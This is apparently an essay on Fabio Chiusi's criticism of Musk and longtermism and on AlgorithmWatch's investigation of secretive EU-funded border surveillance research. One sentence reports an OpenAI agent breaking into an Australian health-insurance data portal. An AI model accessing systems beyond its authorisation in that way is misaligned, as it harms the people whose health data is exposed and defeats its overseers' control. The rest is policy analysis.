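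Musk's later conduct mostly fits them too. According to GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023), he was the biggest celebrity draw around Britain's AI summit in November 2023, where he sat for an interview with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He had been absent from the European debate, but in July 2025 his AI company, xAI, announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That chapter covers severe risks such as loss of control. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright.

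Chiusi objects to how Musk uses the danger of advanced AI and to Musk's neglect of present abuses, but he does not claim that the technology is harmless.

Chiusi also connects longtermism with pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children. Musk has called population decline by far the greatest danger to civilisation. Chiusi argues that if each human being is only a "reservoir of value" for humanity as a whole, it becomes natural to see an embryo as someone not yet born whose potential must be fully realised, and easy to go on to oppose abortion.

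This part of the argument is weak. If what matters is how many people will live, an embryo has no special claim, because a couple who never conceive reduce the total as much as a couple who end a pregnancy. A woman who has an abortion at twenty and two children at thirty may have as many children as she would have had otherwise. MacAskill thinks having children can be good for the world, yet he rejects bans on abortion in the same book. Chiusi may still be right that the two beliefs go together easily in Musk's case, but that would be a fact about Musk's politics and would not follow from longtermism.

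Chiusi rejects the distinction some commentators still make between Musk's companies and his politics, tracing both to the same beliefs. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026) recommends separating Musk the entrepreneur, who is worth studying, from Musk the politician, whose views are "often reprehensible". Musk himself sometimes mixes the two. When he joined Donald Trump on stage at a rally in October 2024, he wore a "Make America Great Again" hat and an "Occupy Mars" T-shirt, according to the British magazine New Humanist.

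### Paura's objections

Others in Italy also criticised longtermism. Irene Doda wrote a pamphlet, *L'utopia dei miliardari* ("The billionaires' utopia"), which Quaderni d'Altri Tempi presents as a response to MacAskill, and Genova University Press' *Pubblicato il libro 'Altruismo efficace e lungotermismo'* announces a volume of critical perspectives. Paura objects to this wider criticism as well as to Chiusi's, and is concerned that such critics will teach people to dismiss any talk of the long term as the creed of a sect.

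He points out that concern for future generations has other, respectable roots. In 2013 an Oxford commission led by Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization, called for institutions that take more account of the long term. Its members included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile. Italy has amended its constitution to protect the interests of future generations. The astronomer Martin Rees has campaigned for the British parliament to consider them too, and unlike Musk, he warns about unregulated technology. Even Asimov and Banks were progressives, and Paura thinks they would have been horrified by Musk.

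These examples show that people can care about the distant future without sharing Musk's politics. But Paura himself notes that Bostrom's institute grew out of the same Oxford Martin School that ran Lamy's commission, so the examples do not show two separate traditions.

Paura also rebuts the common charge that longtermists rank asteroids above climate change because only an asteroid could kill everyone. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of decarbonisation. Paura reports that Ord puts the odds of an extinction-level impact this century at one in 150 million, and the odds of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand. Ord's overall estimate for asteroids and comets is higher, about one in a million, but climate change still comes out a thousand times more likely. This answers the charge about asteroids but does less to answer Chiusi's complaint about Musk,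 because Ord also rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from climate change.

On population, Paura thinks Musk is exaggerating a real problem. Societies are not ready for ageing and decline, and fewer people will not necessarily help the planet if those who remain are richer and consume more.

His most important objection is that worrying about future AI is not necessarily bad "if it does not come at the expense of present problems". He recalls that people dismissed Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic and the Club of Rome's warnings in the 1970s about endless growth. Those examples are selective, since people have also ignored many alarms that proved false. But his main point is sound, because Chiusi shows only that one very rich man talked about extinction and neglected abuses that were already happening. Showing that such talk generally causes such neglect would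 take evidence about many more people and about where their money would otherwise have gone. Chiusi does not appear to have published a reply.

Paura added that superintelligence was not imminent and might never arrive, which was easier to say in April 2023 than it is now. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health-insurance data portal that June, an incident that concerns both people who fear losing control of AI and people who campaign for privacy.

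### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch published its own criticism of longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which sets out the organisation's position. Chiusi did not co-write it. The lead author, Michele Loi, advises the Swiss branch on research and works on biomedical ethics at the University of Zurich, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Michele Loi* page.

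Loi and his co-authors accept that future people matter and that long-term risks from AI deserve attention. They object to how longtermists compare those risks with everything else, above all to the precision of the calculations. In the hospital example, if the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, it saves ten lives on average, and the hospital saves twenty times as many. Nobody can measure which figure is right. Loi and his co-authors say that estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from asking experts for their opinions, whereas the odds for a coin come from tossing it many times.

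They add that the calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against a threat to humanity's survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that showing a bias against such risks would take empirical research. If they are right, longtermists have a reason to support work like AlgorithmWatch's.

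Another objection is that the method only looks neutral. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so making it the priority seems uncontroversial, but the calculation leaves out dignity and justice because nobody can put a number on them. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate one person's basic rights merely because others gain more. This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but it has less force against MacAskill's more moderate version, which makes the future one key priority among others. The paper defines longtermism as the view that effects on the far future "should dominate" decisions, so it mostly addresses the strong version.

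The charge of technological determinism is less convincing. Loi and colleagues say longtermists treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable and so stop asking whether anyone should build it. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article calling for AI development to be shut down as a pessimistic example. But someone who demands a shutdown must think people could stop. His demand is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that longtermists focus on risks that do not threaten AI companies' business, since a shutdown would cost those companies far more than an audit.

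On whether concern about the future takes resources from the present, the paper reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to research on AI safety and alignment. The paper gives no comparable figure for work on present harms and no evidence that the funder would otherwise have spent the money there.

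## The investigation of EU-funded border technology

Chiusi's next large project at AlgorithmWatch, Automation on the Move, dealt with border technology that was mostly still in development. Through its research programmes, Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and Horizon Europe (2021–2027), the EU pays companies, universities and border police to develop drones, sensors, face scanners and software that rates travellers by risk. According to the project's policy brief, *No Access to Border Tech*, the EU gave more than €250 million to 49 such projects between 2014 and 2022. Chiusi wanted to find out what they had produced, whether it worked, and how the EU had checked that it would not harm migrants and other travellers.

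The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for the investigation. AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move* gives the aims as building a coalition with other groups, gathering evidence, analysing particular systems in depth and recommending policies. Chiusi and his colleagues examined more than 20 projects, and their online database now describes 31. The 28 with a stated budget cost about €173 million altogether. The team combined reporting and desk research with access to information requests for documents held by the Research Executive Agency (REA), the EU body that manages the grants.

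AlgorithmWatch took a side from the beginning, promising to challenge an "untenable status quo" and joining ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that campaigns against the surveillance of migrants. Its conclusions therefore need checking against the documents, which Chiusi quotes often enough to make that possible. After more than a year of requests, he concluded that AlgorithmWatch had "failed" in its attempt to assess the projects' methods and ethics.

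### ROBORDER

From May 2017 to August 2021, the Greek research centre CERTH coordinated ROBORDER, a project to develop swarms of unmanned vehicles that would patrol borders in the air, on land, and on and under water. It cost about €8.9 million, of which the EU paid 90%.

A system like this can miss a boat or mistake a fisherman for a smuggler, and outsiders can't judge how often it does either without knowing how the developers tested it and what the results were. In *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024), Chiusi describes asking REA for the consortium's method for evaluating the system's performance. REA refused, citing public security. It also withheld the names of the project's ethics reviewers, citing their privacy, and argued that releasing commercially sensitive information would help the consortium's competitors.

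REA eventually released the evaluation method. It did not release, even in redacted form, a report on how the vehicles would operate and what ethical, legal and security requirements they had to meet. It also redacted everything under the heading "Full details of demos/operational tests", and kept it redacted after Chiusi contested the first batch of redactions. He could therefore learn how the developers meant to measure performance, but not how well the vehicles performed.

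### Civilian research and military customers

Horizon funds only research that focuses exclusively on civilian applications. Researchers may work on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, as long as they intend it for civilian use.

AlgorithmWatch investigated ROBORDER together with ZDF Magazin Royale, a satirical show on German public television. They found that a market analysis from the project listed "military units" as possible users, and that team members had presented the system to prospective officers of the Greek Navy. *Blurred Lines* (Chiusi, 2024) adds that another project document foresaw the results being "used back in the defence sector". ROBORDER's external ethics adviser had found no discussion of the consequences of dual use, "although many of them appear obvious".

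A Commission spokesperson replied that choosing a "military audience" did not "per se call into question the exclusively civilian application" of the project's activities. That is a defensible reading of the rule, since research on a thermal camera for finding lost hikers is still civilian if an army later buys one. It is harder to defend if the engineers already have the army in mind as a customer while they are developing the camera.

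REA did reject one border proposal, EMERALD, for breaking the rule. Its applicants wanted nearly €6 million for an 18-month project to combine data from patrol boats, drones, satellites and other sensors at sea. *EMERALD* (Chiusi, 2024) points out that this closely resembled projects the EU funded. But the proposal named cooperation between civilian and military systems, and a more competitive European defence industry, as major objectives. The applicants protested that they had chosen the word "defence" badly and had meant civilian matters, but the reviewers did not believe them.

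Chiusi asked the Commission why EMERALD had broken the rule when ROBORDER had not. It answered only that the evaluations had found one project exclusively civilian and the other not. He concluded that "we cannot tell" what the difference was, but his documents suggest it may have been when the projects mentioned military uses. EMERALD's applicants made helping the defence industry a goal of the research. ROBORDER's consortium named soldiers as possible buyers of the results, but only in an analysis written after the EU had agreed to fund the project. Similarly, a later report from FLEXI-cross, a set of tools for border checks, listed "Military bodies" among the main customers. The people who reviewed the ROBORDER and FLEXI-cross proposals may therefore have seen nothing to object to. This does not explain why the later documents did not trouble the Commission, which could have settled the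 question by explaining its criteria.

AlgorithmWatch calls EMERALD the only border proposal that the EU has rejected on ethical grounds. The reviewers had listed many other ethical problems, including research on refugees and the potential for criminal or terrorist abuse, but according to the rejection letter, these were not among the grounds for rejection. As far as Chiusi could establish, then, up to the end of 2023 the EU had never rejected a Horizon border project because of what it might do to migrants.

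Counting rejections can make a review process look weaker than it is, since reviewers may also demand changes. Akkerman (2026) explains in *Border Labs*, a report for the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research organisation in Amsterdam, that an ethics screening can require a consortium to appoint an adviser. But he too considers the process weak, because it starts from the applicants' self-assessment and deals mainly with the conduct of the research, such as the treatment of volunteers and their data. His example is FOLDOUT, a system for detecting people through dense foliage. Its ethical guidelines call for a design that always ensures the fundamental rights of the people it detects, although the developers cannot control what border guards do after finding them.

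### Blacked-out pages and missing reports

Document requests could yield little, as with NESTOR, a border surveillance project that ended in April 2023. The project combined unmanned vehicles and sensors with analysis of social media, and the EU contributed about €5 million. According to *The Automation of Fortress Europe* (Chiusi, 2024), it produced 88 documents, the longest of them 388 pages. Forty were not meant for the public, and Chiusi could request only ten in total. When he asked for the grant agreement, which sets out the work and the budget, he received 170 consecutive blacked-out pages. *The Automated Fortress Europe*, his longer article on the investigation, gives the number as 169.

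REA usually set a maximum of ten documents per project. It could also treat requests about several projects as one, which reduced AlgorithmWatch's limit to three documents per project. For a project the size of NESTOR, three documents would be about 3% of the total.

Some of the missing material was supposed to be public already. AlgorithmWatch's *Border Security* (2024) reports that COMPASS2020, a maritime surveillance project, had put only two minor reports online three years after it ended. EURMARS, another maritime project, had published nothing in two years, contrary to its own timetable. When asked about EURMARS and two other projects, REA replied that no reports were missing and that reviewing and approving them took time. The review process could explain a delay of some months but is unlikely to explain one of three years.

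Chiusi chose many of these projects because they were controversial, so REA may be more open about others. For a later article, *The EU's empty promises on sustainable border AI*, he asked for documents behind several projects' claims to be environmentally friendly. REA first sent one heavily redacted report, and released more when he pressed. He learned more by asking the Commission directly. It admitted in writing that the EU had no official definition of "frugal AI", a term the projects used, and no standard way to measure AI's energy consumption.

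### What happened to the results

In August 2025 Chiusi looked at what happened to the technology after the funding ended. REA told him that it had no reports on whether anyone had used or sold the results, and that to its knowledge no other EU institution had any. Grant agreements require participants to make their best effort to exploit their results for four years after a project ends, but REA said it had no legal duty to check. It could say only that none of the projects he asked about had brought its technology to market while still running.

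Some of the technology was nevertheless in use. *The EU Spends Big on Border Tech* (Chiusi, 2025) cites the Border Violence Monitoring Network, which found equipment from both ANDROMEDA and NESTOR at the Evros river, on Greece's border with Turkey. The independent researcher Lena Karamanidou had earlier compared Greek television footage of a border post with equipment from an ANDROMEDA trial. The surveillance pylon and patrol boat matched, and local police had kept using them after the project ended.

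Chiusi presents these discoveries as contradicting REA, but REA had said only that it had no records of use, not that there was no use. A 2022 report commissioned by the Commission's home affairs department is better evidence against the agency. It counts more than 50 examples of successful uptake, drawing partly on the department's internal documents. So at least one part of the Commission had some idea of what it was getting, contrary to the article's title. Either REA did not know about those documents or it did not count them as records of use.

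The consultancy Deloitte asked people who had taken part in more than three EU security research projects how many of those projects had reached the market, undergone further development or found a user in another organisation. Only some had, according to 66% (81 people), while 9% (11 people) said none and 23% said most. These percentages are shares of respondents, not projects, and "some" could mean one in ten or four in ten. Participants had good reason to remember their successes, yet fewer than a quarter said that most of their projects had achieved any of these outcomes.

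ROBORDER's fate is unclear. Chiusi writes that its output contributed to REACTION, a later border project that the Greek migration ministry coordinates, but CERTH would not tell him which parts. Akkerman found no sign of ROBORDER-related activity after 2021.

A second article that August, *Border Surveillance on the Move to Enforce Restrictive Measures* (Chiusi, 2025), covers two projects that began in late 2024 and could reuse technology from ROBORDER, NESTOR and others. BorderForce, with €4 million from the EU, is developing mobile surveillance towers and command posts for border guards. Its participants complain that fixed equipment covers only 13% of the EU's external borders. SEAGUARD is meant to do similar work at sea, and its consortium includes Portugal's defence ministry. REA's director, Marc Tachelet, refused to release more of the grant agreement, writing that disclosure could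 threaten "security and defence operations", even though the project has an exclusively civilian focus.

Chiusi also concludes that both projects increase automated discrimination, but he had too little evidence for that. REA had blacked out nearly all of SEAGUARD's grant agreement, including the headings, and he based the claim mainly on what campaigners told him about border technology in general.

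### Ineffective and dangerous

In its policy brief, AlgorithmWatch states that many of the tools "do not work as intended" and that they threaten human rights. Some tools harm people by getting things wrong.

iBorderCtrl, a Horizon 2020 project that ran from 2016 to 2019, is the clearest case. An animated border guard would question travellers through a webcam while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed lies. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation whom Akkerman quotes, called the system "not credible". Suppose that 10,000 people use such a system, 50 of them lie, and it judges both liars and honest people correctly 80% of the time. It will catch 40 liars and also accuse 1,990 honest travellers. About 98% of the people it sends for further questioning will have told the truth.

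The ITFLOWS project developed software to predict asylum applications and possible tensions between migrants and residents, partly from posts on Twitter. Its own board of users, which included the Red Cross and Oxfam, warned that misuse could lead to closed borders and violence. A government that wants to close a border could cite an alarming forecast even if it was inaccurate.

Surveillance drones are dangerous mainly if they work. Akkerman quotes Edin Omanovic of Privacy International, who feared that ROBORDER's swarms would help border forces already involved in pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. A drone that finds nobody would not help them. Critics can consistently say both that border technology doesn't work and that it is dangerous if they are discussing different tools, or different purposes of the same tool, but they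 have to specify which tool or purpose they mean.

The brief's claim that many tools do not work goes beyond the evidence. Chiusi wrote that he could not know whether NESTOR had worked as intended. He had anonymous accounts of poor results, and a statement from the identity-fraud project EINSTEIN that few earlier European innovations against such fraud had become operational. Akkerman agrees that few projects produce anything immediately usable, though he thinks they still advance the technology.

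Chiusi also objects to the tools regardless of how well they work. In *Against Automated Fortress Europe*, a talk at the re:publica conference with the researcher Antonella Napolitano, he argued that AI would not "solve" migration and would entrench the discrimination that migrants already face. Here he applied the criticism of solutionism from his books to borders. It is an argument about migration policy, and it will not persuade someone who wants stricter borders.

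The EU has reasons for the research besides keeping people out. A Horizon Europe call that DevelopmentAid reprints in *Horizon Europe (2021 - 2027)* asks for ways to check ferry passengers and vehicles without long queues. It suggests that better risk management could reduce the use of personal data, and requires projects to assess the risk of bias. Surveillance at sea can also help rescuers find a sinking boat, though this depends on the crews' orders. Chiusi's investigation has little evidence about how often these systems have helped save anyone.

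### The case for secrecy

Tachelet's main argument for withholding SEAGUARD's details was that smugglers or hostile states could use them to find weaknesses and avoid detection. This is clearly true of some information, since anyone who knows a sensor's range and the hours when a drone recharges can plan around them. The argument is much weaker for an ethics assessment, and it does not explain why REA at first refused to say how the developers of a finished project had evaluated it.

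The commercial argument has partly succeeded in court. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued REA for documents about iBorderCtrl. In 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal, but held that commercial interests outweighed the public's interest in much of the material. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023, as Biometric Update reported in *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics*. The companies and universities that carry out Horizon projects own the results, even when the public has paid the whole cost.

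These rulings make it harder to accuse REA of simply ignoring the law. They also show why Chiusi's requests would often have failed even if the agency had been more helpful. For such requests to succeed more often, the EU would have to change its rules on access or attach stricter conditions to its grants.

### The AI Act

Chiusi thinks the AI Act of 2024 could have been a counterweight. He complains that member states rejected most of the proposed safeguards and bans on migration technology, and that the Act does not impose strict transparency and oversight on it.

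He is right about public transparency and exaggerates about oversight. The Act classes four kinds of border system as high-risk, as eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's border databases, and the European Commission set out:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- software that assesses the risk posed by someone entering a country;
- software that helps officials decide on asylum, visa and residence applications;
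- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except by verifying travel documents.

Border police may use a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's wherever other laws allow it, but such systems are high-risk and have to meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among other things.

Developers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database, but according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, those for migration and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see, so a journalist could not use the database to find out which system a border post was running. According to the European Commission's *Annex 8*, developers of these systems also do not supply the instructions for use that other entries include. The Act largely excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, so most of the work Chiusi investigated would have fallen outside it.

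As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for migration systems. According to eu-LISA, AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases need not comply until the end of 2030 if they are in service before 2 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still shows that deadline after the amendment. The delay strengthens Chiusi's complaint.

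### What the project recommends

AlgorithmWatch wants the EU to publish the ethics assessments of border projects, including the risks they identify and the measures against them. It also wants migrants, independent academics, journalists and civil society groups to have a formal say in the research, and the EU to explain how it decides that a project is exclusively civilian. Publishing those criteria would cost little and seems unlikely to help smugglers.

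AlgorithmWatch asks for a much lower legal threshold for an "overriding public interest" in disclosing documents, and for that interest generally to come before commercial ones. This addresses the obstacle that Breyer met in court, but it could also discourage some companies from applying for grants, a possibility the brief does not discuss. On security, AlgorithmWatch asks authorities to weigh secrecy against the public's right to know, so difficult cases would still depend on the kind of judgement that Chiusi found so unsatisfactory at REA.

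The brief also calls on the EU to disclose systematically which research projects have contributed to systems in use. Participants must already try to exploit their results for four years, so the EU could require them to report each year what they have sold, licensed or handed over to border police.
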